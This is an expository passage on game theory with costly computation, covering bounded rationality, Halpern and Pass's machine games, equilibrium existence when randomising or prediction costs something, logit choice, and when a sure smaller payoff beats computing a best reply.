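# Games in which thinking costs something: how the price of computation changes mutual prediction and strategic choice

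## Best replies, mutual prediction and the price of thinking

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general formulation in 1944, and economists, biologists, political scientists and computer scientists have used it since. Standard game theory assumes that players can work through every consequence of every choice, including what the other players will work out about them, without reducing their own payoffs.

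Since the 1980s some economists and computer scientists have dropped the assumption that thinking is free. In their models each player has a computation cost, an amount subtracted from its payoff for the time, memory, randomness or reasoning its strategy uses. One question is when a player does better to stop looking for the best choice and take a smaller but certain payoff. Another is whether computation costs leave the players jointly better or worse off than they would be if thinking were free.

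### Games and best responses

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number, which is higher for outcomes the player prefers. The players may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. A strategy is a full plan of what to do in every situation the player could meet. When each player moves only once, without knowing the others' moves, choosing a strategy can be as simple as choosing an action.

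The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police offer two suspects leniency for betraying each other. Each player can cooperate (stay silent) or defect (betray the other). In the table, Ann's payoff comes first and Bob's second.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, taking what the others do as given. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is her best response either way, and Bob faces the same payoffs, so it is his too. If both players optimise unilaterally, each searching for a best response without any agreement with the other, they get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia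 of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that promises do not help, because a player who believes the other's promise to cooperate gains by breaking their own.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A player who switches alone from mutual defection lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can gain 1 by defecting alone.

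In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike most games, Ann doesn't need to predict what Bob will do. Defection is best for her whatever he chooses, so knowing his choice in advance is worth nothing to her. Prediction becomes valuable in this game only if Bob's choice can depend on what he learns about Ann, as it can when each player is a program the other can read.

### The regress of mutual prediction

In most games a player does need to predict what the others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them on the far bank. The first bridge is safe, rocks sometimes fall on the second, and cobras live on the third. If nobody were chasing him, the fugitive would take the safe bridge. But the pursuer will expect him there, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. She can follow that reasoning too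 and wait by the rocks, which seems to favour the cobras, until he realises that she can foresee this as well. She can find any good reason he finds for choosing a bridge, and she has just as much trouble deciding where to wait.

Ann's best response depends on what Bob will do, which depends on what he predicts she will do, which depends on what he thinks she predicts of him. This chain of predictions has no natural end, and each step takes work. According to one account, level-k reasoning, people start from some default action and take only a few steps.

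Game theorists have a different solution, which a smaller game shows more clearly. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob simultaneously show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser always wants to switch. Players can instead use mixed strategies, which give each action a probability. If Bob shows heads with probability *q*, Ann can expect *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. She does better with heads when *q* is above ½ and with tails when it is below ½, but in both cases Bob would then want to change his play. Her two actions have the same expected payoff only when *q* = ½. The same holds with the roles reversed, so in equilibrium both players toss a fair coin and expect 0. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least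 one equilibrium if players can mix in this way.

If Bob randomises evenly, Ann gets 0 on average whether she plays heads, plays tails or tosses a coin. The toss is therefore no better for her than the alternatives, but she loses nothing by tossing as long as it is free.

### Where the regress could rest

The regress could stop at an equilibrium. If Ann and Bob are at an equilibrium and each is right about the other, another round of reasoning won't change what either of them does. The definition of equilibrium doesn't specify how they got there.

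Rationality alone does not guarantee that players reach an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game in which two players each get 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will choose low, and Bob is certain that Ann will choose high. She chooses low, he chooses high, and both get nothing, although each made the best response to their own belief. For two players, equilibrium follows if both are rational and each knows what the other is choosing. Common knowledge of rationality (both are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on) is neither necessary nor sufficient. Critics of the equilibrium concept have therefore asked how players who choose simultaneously could come to hold correct beliefs about each other's choices.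 Defenders point to shared history, culture or evolution, which is a plausible explanation for a convention such as driving on the left but less plausible for two strangers in a new game.

Equilibrium can also be interpreted without assuming that players reason. On this view, a mixed strategy describes a large population in which, for example, half the members always show heads and half always show tails. Selection or imitation, rather than calculation, would then have to bring the population to equilibrium.

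Neither reading accounts for the computation involved. The standard definition of equilibrium treats two strategies with the same payoff as equally good, even if one takes a glance to carry out and the other takes a year of calculation.

### Bounded rationality

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to theories of choice that ignore the effort of calculation. The "economic man" of the textbooks knows his alternatives and can calculate which of them ranks highest. Simon wanted to replace him with an organism that has limited information and limited computing power. He argued that these limits belong among the constraints of the choice problem, just as an animal's top speed does.

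Simon's main example was chess. From a middle-game position, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each side, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two positions, Simon instead looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and rejected the move only if one of them spoiled it. He had to examine fewer than 100 variations each time. A player using this procedure looks for a good move rather than the best one. Similarly, a house seller who has settled on $15,000 as acceptable can take the first offer that reaches it. This rule later became known as satisficing, and Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for his wider proposal in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

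Simon also saw that a theory of choice could count effort as a cost. He wrote that when gathering information is costly, part of the decision is how much to gather, and that if the costs and payoffs were in the same units, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. He did not build his theory this way, because he thought organisms generally do not know these costs, whereas much of the later work on costly computation assumes they do.

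### A limit and a price

Bounded rationality can enter a game as a computation limit, which is a fixed bound on what a player can compute, or as a price on computation. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, trace the first approach to Abraham Neyman, who in 1985 restricted players to simple machines of bounded size. Computation within the bound doesn't reduce a player's payoff. They trace the second to Ariel Rubinstein, who in 1986 let players choose a machine of any size but made their payoffs depend on how many internal states it had.

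An example from Halpern and Pass shows how a limit on computation differs from a price on it. A player sees a random odd number with *n* binary digits and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. In standard game theory, the player should work out the answer however large *n* is. Under a computation limit, she does so whenever the test fits within her bound, and otherwise she cannot run it, whatever the reward. Under a price, she compares $2 minus the cost of the test with the sure $1, so she runs the test only if it costs less than $1. If the prize rises from $2 to $200, a player whose bound is too tight for the test behaves as before, but one who faces a price will now run the test if it costs less than $199. Whether people think harder when more is at stake is therefore evidence about which model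 fits them.

A limit on computation is a special kind of price, zero up to the bound and prohibitive beyond it. Under a more general price, each player decides how much to think, and the others have reason to care what it decides. In repeated matching pennies, for example, Ann might produce her heads and tails from a hidden pattern. Halpern and Pass observe that a sequence is random enough if it looks random given the computation that the opponent is willing to spend on predicting it. How elaborate Ann's pattern should be depends on how hard Bob will look for it, and how hard Bob should look depends on how elaborate it is, so the amount of thinking is itself a strategic choice. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its action, its amount of thinking, or both. Machine games formalize this idea by having each player choose a program to play for it and bear the cost of the computation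 the program uses.

If thinking has a cost, a second regress arises, separate from the one between Ann and Bob. Deciding how much to think itself takes costly thought, and so does deciding how much to think about that decision. The statistician Leonard Savage ran into the problem in 1967. By the standard theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π ought to compute the digit, even if computing it would cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to build the cost of thinking into the theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, counts this regress of higher-order decisions among the best-known paradoxes of bounded rationality.

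Halpern and Pass stop the regress by assuming that players know how much utility they would lose by running each machine, and that they lose none by working out which machine is best. They defend this assumption for players with enough experience of the game, where it seems reasonable. But Simon thought organisms lack this knowledge, so such results are a poor guide to how someone will play a game for the first time.

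### Safe options

The $1 for declining to answer is a safe option, meaning a choice whose payoff is certain, or has a guaranteed minimum, whatever the others do and without any computation. Game theorists measure safety by the maximin payoff, the most that a player can guarantee itself. The player finds it by comparing the worst payoff each strategy could bring and choosing the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation could bring 0 and defection brings at least 1, so the maximin payoff is 1. In matching pennies, a player who chooses either heads or tails could lose 1, while one who tosses a fair coin is guaranteed 0 on average. A player can apply this rule without using probabilities or predicting the opponent.

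In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, maximin play and equilibrium play coincide. In other games they can differ, and prediction is worth at most the gap between what a player can guarantee itself and what it could get by predicting well.

Sometimes no fast procedure can guarantee a better result than a choice made without computing. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies one decision maker, with no opponent, who sees a signal about the state of the world and knows the process that generated it. Suppose one action yields 4 in good weather and 1 in bad, and another yields 2 in both. Always taking the same action, whichever it is, secures at least half of the best payoff available in each state. Liu proves that no efficient deterministic rule can guarantee a larger share for every signal and every process that might generate it,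 assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Under a related assumption, always choosing the optimal action is also infeasible, unless one action is best in every state, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma. These are worst-case results, and many ordinary signals are easy to interpret.

A player may also take a safe option for reasons unrelated to computing. Someone who prefers a sure $1 to an even chance of $3 or nothing is showing risk aversion, since the gamble is worth $1.50 on average and there is nothing left to work out. Where losses are possible, loss aversion can have the same effect. A 2024 meta-analysis cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality found that people weigh losses, on average, 1.97 times as heavily as equal gains. In the prime-number game, by contrast, a player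 who runs a reliable test ends with $2 minus a known cost. She bears no risk, so if she takes the $1 instead, it is because the test costs too much.

Even a player indifferent to risk would rather have the dollar than guess. About one odd number in 35 is prime at a length of 100 binary digits, so always guessing "not prime" would lose about $27 a round on average. An experimenter can tell the two motives apart by holding the money payoffs fixed and making the computation cheaper. Once the test costs less than $1, the player who was avoiding its cost starts to run it. The player who turned down the even gamble still takes the sure dollar, because that decision involved no calculation.

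### Three kinds of evidence

Theorists can prove that an equilibrium exists at a given computation cost, or that none does, for every player who meets a model's assumptions, but other methods are needed to establish whether anyone meets them. In simulated populations, researchers set many strategies against one another, subtract more from the payoffs of complicated strategies, let those with high payoffs multiply, and record which survive. No player has to find the best program by reasoning, but the outcome can depend on the starting mix of strategies, the mutation rate and the size of the deduction, all of which the researchers choose. Experimenters put real people into games and vary the stakes, the time allowed or the difficulty of the reasoning. They control the payoffs exactly, but they cannot observe the cost of thinking and have to infer it from what their subjects do.

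## Theory: players who choose a program and pay for running it

Standard game theory is the special case of a machine game in which the computation that players' programs use doesn't affect anyone's payoff. When it does, several basic results fail, including Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium.

### How a machine game works

Halpern and Pass start from games in which each player has private information, called its type. In an auction, a bidder's type might be the most it is willing to pay. The types are drawn at random from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player chooses a program before learning its type, and the program then reads the type and outputs an action. The programs are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which have a finite number of internal states and read and write symbols on a tape. They can also read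 random bits, which serve as coin tosses.

A complexity function assigns a number to each run of a program. The number can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program, the random bits it reads, or some combination. It depends on the input as well as the program, because the same program may finish quickly on one type and slowly on another. Player *i*'s payoff is

*u*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, *c*),

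where *t* lists every player's type, *a* every player's action and *c* the complexity of every player's program. In the simplest games, this is what the player wins minus the complexity of its own program. The general form also covers races, in which it matters to Ann that she computes an answer before Bob does, a case that Halpern and Pass (2008) raised in an early draft of the framework, *Game Theory with Costly Computation*.

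Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, except that players choose programs and payoffs are averaged over types and coin tosses. If no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching programs, the programs form an ε-equilibrium. Game theorists often justify ε-equilibria by saying that nobody bothers to change strategy for a tiny gain. In a machine game, they can model this reluctance explicitly by subtracting slightly more than ε from a player's payoff for switching, which turns the ε-equilibrium into an exact one.

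### Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomising

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. The standard game has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability ⅓. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a deterministic program, which always plays the same action, and 2 for using a program that randomises. The game then has no equilibrium.

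Suppose Bob's program plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Before costs, Ann's expected payoff is *s* − *p* from rock, *r* − *s* from paper and *p* − *r* from scissors. If she randomises, her expected payoff is a weighted average of these three numbers, so a program that always plays the action with the largest expected payoff does at least as well before costs. That program also costs 1 less, so randomising is never a best response for either player.

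That leaves only pairs of deterministic programs. In any such pair, at least one player is not winning. That player can switch to the action that beats the other's at no extra cost, gaining 1 if they were drawing or 2 if they were losing, so no pair of programs is stable.

Halpern and Pass say Ann's better program is the one that beats Bob's most likely action, but that isn't always her best choice. If Bob plays rock 51% of the time and scissors 49%, paper earns her 0.02 on average and rock earns her 0.49. The proof needs only the weaker fact that some single action is always at least as good as a mixture.

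The proof works however small the charge is. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) restates the example with an arbitrarily small charge ε for randomising and none for deterministic programs. If both players randomise evenly, though, neither can gain more than ε by switching, so they are at an ε-equilibrium. Randomising evenly is also still the safer option for Ann, since it guarantees her −ε on average whatever Bob does, while any fixed action could lose her 1. With the original charges of 1 and 2, it is no safer, because both kinds of program guarantee her −2.

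Equilibrium can fail even without a direct charge for randomness. In another version of the game, the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and later steps reduce the player's payoff. A program that tosses at most *T* fair coins can only produce probabilities of the form *m*/2ᵀ, and ⅓ is not one of them. To get exactly ⅓, a program can toss two coins, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. This may take any number of tries, so the program sometimes runs past the free steps. A player using such a program would do better with a deterministic reply, which is free. If both programs always stop in time, at least one of them plays the three moves with slightly unequal probabilities, and a player can gain by exploiting this.

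The possible gain is tiny, however. If a program tosses up to 10,000 coins in pairs and plays rock when every toss comes up tails, its opponent can gain at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per game by always playing paper. The game no longer has an exact equilibrium, but an approximate one is just as good for any practical purpose. The gain is much larger in the version that subtracts an extra 1 from a player's payoff for randomising, because a player who stops randomising gains as much as a win is worth.

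### When an equilibrium does exist

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free, however much the rest of the computation costs. They assume finitely many types and a finite list of deterministic programs. Players may choose from the list at random at no cost, but they still pay for the program they end up running. Choosing a program is then an ordinary finite game, with the computation costs subtracted from the payoffs, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

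The proof must also show that a program can carry out the mixing, because an equilibrium that no program could play would be useless in a machine game. A number is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired accuracy. Most real numbers are not computable, and Nash showed that in some games with rational payoffs, every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

To rule this out, Halpern and Pass assume that the payoffs and the probabilities of the types are computable. An equilibrium requires that the probabilities in each player's strategy are non-negative and sum to 1, and that no player gains by switching. These conditions are polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients. A theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg implies that if such a system has a solution in the real numbers, it also has one in the computable numbers. Nash's theorem guarantees a real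 solution, so a computable one exists too.

A program can then play the equilibrium by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per option, each as long as that option's probability. It tosses coins to generate the digits of a binary fraction, and stops once the digits show which segment the fraction falls in. It stops with probability 1, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough, so the theorem needs all the tosses to be free and doesn't cover the game with 10,000 free steps.

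The assumption that players can randomise without extra computation is probably unreasonable if a mixed strategy means that Ann must produce unpredictable behaviour in her head. It is reasonable if the probabilities describe what Bob believes about Ann, or the share of a population that uses each program, because then nobody has to randomise.

An equilibrium can also exist when randomness is heavily penalized, provided that prediction is too. Halpern and Pass model a tennis server who chooses left or right many times, and a receiver who can guess each serve or decline to guess, which guarantees a payoff of exactly 0. The server incurs a prohibitive penalty for using more than a few truly random bits, but can feed those bits into a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches them into a long sequence that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. The receiver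 incurs a small penalty for running a simple predictor and a prohibitive one for running a predictor strong enough to break the generator. If the small penalty outweighs the slight edge a simple predictor could give, then neither player gains by changing strategy when the server uses the generator and the receiver doesn't guess. Cryptographers generally believe that suitable generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

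### Private information

The revelation principle is a basic tool for designing auctions, votes and other mechanisms. Under this principle, if a mechanism with a trusted mediator has an equilibrium, some mediator can achieve the same result by asking each player to report its whole type truthfully and then recommending an action. Designers can therefore consider only mechanisms that ask for a full report.

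This fails if reporting costs something. Suppose Ann and Bob each hold a string of 100 binary digits, and the two strings are either identical or agree in at most five places. Each player gets 1 if they correctly guess which is the case and have sent the mediator no more than six digits, and 0 otherwise. If both send their first six digits and the mediator tells them whether these match, they always guess correctly, because strings that agree in at most five places must differ somewhere in the first six. Reporting the full string gives a player 0, so no mediator can make truthful full reporting an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass note that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm made a similar point in 2004.

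When computation has a cost, a program that is best on average may also not be best for each type. In a standard game, a best response on average is a best response for every type that can occur, because otherwise the player could improve it by changing only what it does for one type. In a machine game, such a change can make the program more costly, since the program must first work out which type it has been given. In the prime-number game, for instance, a program that declines to answer can be the best on average, although for any particular prime a program that prints "prime" would earn more. The player cannot exploit this without finding out which numbers are prime, which costs too much.

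Charging for computation can also favour randomising. In a standard mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent between the actions they mix, so critics have asked why the player would mix them in the right proportions. In a machine game, a randomised program can be strictly better than every deterministic one, because the fastest known methods for some problems use random numbers.

### Faster programs and arms races

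Computer scientists often assume a limit on computation instead of a price. The usual limit is polynomial time, under which a program's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) shows that a Nash equilibrium can fail to exist under this limit too.

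The game uses one-way functions, which are quick to compute but which no fast program can reverse. In the game of size *n*, both players receive about log *n* puzzles, each of which asks them to reverse such a function. The player who solves more puzzles wins 1 from the other. Solving puzzle number *i* by trying every possibility takes about *nⁱ* attempts. If both players' programs run for at most *nʳ* steps, then for large *n* they will almost never solve more than 60*r* puzzles. A program that runs for about *n*⁶⁰ʳ⁺² steps can solve 60*r* + 1 of them by brute force, and it still runs in polynomial time. One player's gain is the other's loss, so whichever programs they choose, at least one player expects a payoff of 0 or less. That player can raise its expected payoff to almost 1 by switching to a slower program, so no pair of polynomial-time programs is an equilibrium.

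The proof needs a stronger assumption than the abstract suggests. It requires functions that stay hard to reverse even for programs with exponentially long running times, not just one-way functions in general. Neither assumption has been proved, since either would imply P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

The arms race happens because extra running time does not reduce the players' payoffs. If each step reduced them even slightly, no player would escalate far, since each further puzzle multiplies the work by about *n* while the prize stays the same. An equilibrium might still not exist, for the same reason as in costly rock-paper-scissors, but the players would no longer gain by computing ever longer.

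A fixed limit on steps can have the same effect as charging for them. In another game from the same paper, each player has exactly *T* steps. They play matching pennies and then use their remaining steps to print as many characters as they can, with a bonus of 1 for the player who prints more. Tossing a coin carries no charge, but it takes at least one step, so a player who randomises prints fewer characters than it could have. Halpern and colleagues show that this game has no equilibrium, or even an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

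### Choosing to forget

A program's run is a series of moves, and a player might want to change programs partway through. Sequential equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium, requires a strategy to be optimal at every point the player could reach, including points it doesn't expect to reach. To apply the idea to machine games, Halpern and Pass treat the program's internal state as everything the player knows at that moment. A program with fewer states remembers less, so if using memory lowers a player's payoff, the player may rationally choose a program that forgets.

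The program that looks best at the start may therefore not look best later. In one of their examples, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A short program earns 2 on input 0 and 4 on input 1, with no deduction for running it. A longer program earns 3 on input 0 and 4 on input 1, but 0.75 is deducted in either case for its extra states.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short program** | 2 | 4 | 3 |
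| **Longer program** | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

The short program is better on average, but a player that has seen a 0 would prefer the longer one, because it no longer cares about the extra cost on input 1. Halpern and Pass define two kinds of sequential equilibrium to deal with this. In the *ex ante* kind, the player commits to a program in advance, and the definition considers only changes that leave the cost of other possible runs the same. In the *interim* kind, the player can reconsider at every state and make any available change. The short program satisfies the ex ante definition but not the interim one.

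The two definitions agree if the cost of a run depends only on what happens during that run, as running time does. If the set of programs is finite, any game that has a Nash equilibrium also has an *ex ante* sequential equilibrium with the same outcomes. If every state has a positive cost, every Nash equilibrium is also an *ex ante* sequential equilibrium, because no player keeps states that its program never uses.

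Forgetting information, or never reading it, can leave both players worse off. Suppose Ann can end a game immediately, which gives each player 1, or pass the move to Bob, who can then give them both 3 or both 0. In standard theory, sequential equilibrium rules out Ann ending the game because she expects Bob to choose 0, since Bob would choose 3 if he got the move. In the machine version, Bob can use a program that never reads Ann's move and always chooses 0. He never learns that Ann has passed, so he never reaches a state in which he would want to change. When players are charged for states, the program with the lowest charge halts without output. Halpern and Pass treat an empty output as Ann ending the game or Bob choosing 0. Under that rule, both players using this program and getting 1 each is a sequential equilibrium. With a moderate charge, the outcome that gives both players 3, before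 charges are subtracted, is also an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that such results depend on how the analyst translates outputs into actions.

### A price on precision

In costly rock-paper-scissors, the cheap programs are the predictable ones. Other models make unpredictable behaviour cheap and precise behaviour expensive. In these models a player chooses probabilities *p*ᵢ for its actions, and pays more the further they are from being equal. If action *i* has an expected payoff of *u*ᵢ, the player maximises

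Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ − (1/β) Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

The entropy of the choice, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, is highest when all the actions are equally likely and zero when the player is certain to take one of them. When β is high, choosing precisely subtracts little from the player's payoff. At the maximum, *u*ᵢ − (ln *p*ᵢ + 1)/β must be the same for every action, since otherwise the player could gain by moving some probability from one action to another. So *p*ᵢ is proportional to exp(β*u*ᵢ), a rule that economists call logit choice. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the player takes the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 99.3% of the time if β is 5.

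Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, derive this rule from the effort a person must make to carry out an intended choice reliably. Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, derives it by taking the view of an outside observer who knows how well a player does on average and assumes as little else as possible about its behaviour. He also interprets the entropy term as a cost of computation, and points out that an analyst cannot subtract this cost from the payoff of each action because it depends on the whole set of probabilities, not on the action the player takes.

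An equilibrium always exists in these games. Each player's probabilities depend smoothly on the others', so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used, guarantees a set of probabilities in which each player's are a logit reply to the others'. In rock-paper-scissors, if Bob plays each action with probability ⅓, all of Ann's actions have an expected payoff of 0, and her logit reply is to randomise evenly too. Randomising evenly also requires the least precision, so the standard equilibrium remains an equilibrium at any price of precision.

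In *Thermal Min-Max Games*, Ichikawa (2026) lets the two players in a zero-sum game have different values of β. One player moves first and the other responds. If precision becomes free for the responder and then for the leader, the value of the game approaches the standard one. Ichikawa also derives typical values for very large games with random payoffs. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that has not been fully proved for this case, but its predictions closely match numerical results for games of moderate size.

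Charging players for precision can help or hurt them, depending on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. If β is 1, both players cooperate 27% of the time and earn 1.27 each on average. Subtracting the cost of being more precise than a coin toss leaves 1.16, which is still more than the 1 they earn when precision is free. They gain because a player who lapses into cooperating loses 1 but gives the other player 2. In a game where both get 2 for choosing "high" together and less otherwise, lapses from "high" can only lower their earnings.

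Logit models leave out part of the cost of thinking. The player pays for acting precisely on the expected payoffs but learns those payoffs for free, even though they depend on what the opponent will do. In a machine game, predicting the opponent can also have a cost. So the survival of equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors shows that equilibrium depends on which behaviour has a low cost, not that costly prediction is harmless.

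### Can costs explain anything?

A theorist with enough freedom to choose the costs can make almost any behaviour look rational. Halpern and Pass show this themselves for any standard game and any strategies that programs can carry out. If all other programs cost enough, each player's best choice is to follow the given strategy, whatever the others do.

They reply that people keep using strategies they know are not optimal because switching takes effort, so a model with switching costs describes real behaviour. They also argue that the framework gains content from specific assumptions, such as that using memory or randomness is costly. These assumptions can be tested. For example, if people cooperate in repeated games because remembering the round number takes effort, a display showing how many rounds remain should change their behaviour.

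The reply works for costs that a researcher fixes in advance or measures in one game and applies to another, but not for costs inferred from the behaviour they are meant to explain. Halpern and Pass list measuring the cost of computation in experiments as future work.

### Who pays for choosing the program?

A machine game doesn't count the computation needed to find the best program. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that it also leaves out the computation needed to work out the players' probabilities, their payoffs and the list of available programs. A chess player, by contrast, must work to think of promising moves before comparing them. Halpern and Pass suggest a model in which a player starts with a few programs it understands. One of these is to think further, which may produce new programs or better estimates of the old ones. The player could stop thinking whenever it believed it had enough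 good alternatives. They had not worked this model out.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) takes up Savage's worry and asks whether models of this type contradict themselves. In these models, people choose actions imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, yet they choose their decision procedures perfectly.

In one of Lipman's examples, a person can take $100 or a prize that is worth $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The number determines the prize's value, but Lipman treats the person as uncertain about it because they don't know whether the number is prime. Computing removes the uncertainty by ruling out possibilities that were logically inconsistent all along. The person can therefore take the $100, take the prize, or do the calculation. They may also be unsure whether their calculator can handle the number, which adds the option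 of finding out, and so on.

Lipman proves that this expansion eventually ends in a complete list, one that already contains every way of resolving the person's uncertainty about the options on it. The process may have to continue beyond any ordinary infinite sequence of steps. The theorist, not the person, goes through these steps to construct a full description of how the person sees the situation. Lipman argues that, given this description, the theorist can consistently assume that the person takes whichever option seems best.

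This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't tell anyone when to stop thinking. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that people do stop after finitely many steps and asks what makes stopping rational. Thorstad objects that the further such a hierarchy extends, the less it resembles any problem that a person with limited abilities faces. He also objects to judging an action solely by the procedure that led to it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Relying on quick reasoning may be sensible in general, since checking everything would take too long, but Thorstad maintains that both the quick reasoning and the answer are irrational in this case.

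Machine games already allow for part of this distinction. A program can be the best choice and still give the wrong answer on a particular input, just as a best response on average may not be a best response for each type.

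## Theory: when a sure smaller payoff beats a computed best reply

A player with a safe option should spend no more on computing than the answer could add to the safe payoff. This rule is easy to apply when there is no opponent, but an opponent may exploit a player who always plays safe or make the answer harder to find.

### The prime-number game

In the prime-number game of Halpern and Pass, a right answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000 and declining to answer earns 1, so a reliable test is worth running only if it costs less than 1. The penalty doesn't affect this threshold, because a player who uses a reliable test never incurs it.

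The penalty does matter to a player who guesses. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime, and since all primes above 2 are odd, the share among odd numbers is twice that. For numbers of 100 binary digits, ln *N* is about 69, so the share *p* is 2/69, or 2.9%. A player who always answers "composite" (not prime) can expect

2(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* = 2 − 1002*p* ≈ −27.

At this length, declining is the best choice for anyone who isn't going to run a test. Halpern and Pass suggest that most people would decline once the numbers became large enough. But for a player who cares only about the average payoff, declining stops being the best choice at about 2,900 digits. Beyond that length, fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so answering "composite" without testing the number earns more than 1 on average. Someone who still takes the sure 1 is avoiding a small chance of a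 large loss rather than the work of a calculation.

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, use a version in which correctly saying whether a number is prime earns $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000 and declining earns $1. They expect many people to decline on all but simple numbers. But for a random odd number of 100 binary digits, answering "composite" without computing anything earns about $942 on average. Declining makes sense only for someone who strongly dislikes risk or suspects the number wasn't chosen at random. Because a player can guess, the most they should pay for a primality test is about $58, rather than $999. In general, computing the answer is worthwhile only if it costs less than it adds to the best payoff available without it, whether from the safe option or a guess.

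A player can also compute a little before deciding. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes running a quick test that is usually right, and declining if it gives no answer soon. With a penalty of 1,000 for a wrong answer, a test that always gives an answer must be wrong less than once in 1,002 times to beat declining, even if it costs nothing. Dividing by 3, 5 and 7 is safer, because a large number divisible by any of them is certainly composite. About 54% of large odd numbers are. A player who answers "composite" for those numbers and declines for the rest expects 1.54 before costs, which is 0.54 more than always declining, so the three divisions are worthwhile if they cost less than 0.54.

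Halpern and Pass acknowledge that real computers test numbers of this size almost instantly, and ask the reader to imagine someone without a computer. Whether the test is worth running therefore depends on how the effort it takes compares with the gain. Even a very easy test isn't worth running if the gain is smaller than the effort, while a slow one is worth running if the prize is large enough.

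When computation has a cost, people may pay for information that only reduces the computation they need to do. In an example from Halpern and Pass, a secret worth $1,000,000 is in a strongbox whose combination has 40 binary digits. If each attempt costs a cent, even one isn't worth making, because its expected gain is about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Someone who knows the first 20 digits needs about 524,000 attempts on average, which cost about $5,240. Knowing those digits is therefore worth almost $995,000, although they reveal nothing about the secret and would have no value under the usual calculation, which ignores the cost of computation.

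The safe option can also be something the player already has. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older faculty who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than new faculty did. Halpern and Pass take up an explanation from William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who reported the pattern. People who are fairly happy with their plan know its value from experience and may reasonably decide that studying the others isn't worth the effort. New faculty have no existing plan to keep. Loss aversion would produce much the same pattern, so the example is consistent with people avoiding the effort of thinking but doesn't establish that they do.

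### Guessing a hidden coin

Suppose Bob hides a coin with either heads or tails facing up. Ann can guess which, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, or she can take a sure payoff *s* between 0 and 1 instead. Before choosing, she can find out which side is up, but this lowers her payoff by *c*. If Bob is a program, she might find out by running it.

If Bob randomises evenly, a blind guess is worth 0 to Ann, the safe option is worth *s*, and learning the answer is worth 1 − *c*. So she learns the answer only if *c* is below 1 − *s*. With *s* = 0.4, she takes the safe option once *c* passes 0.6.

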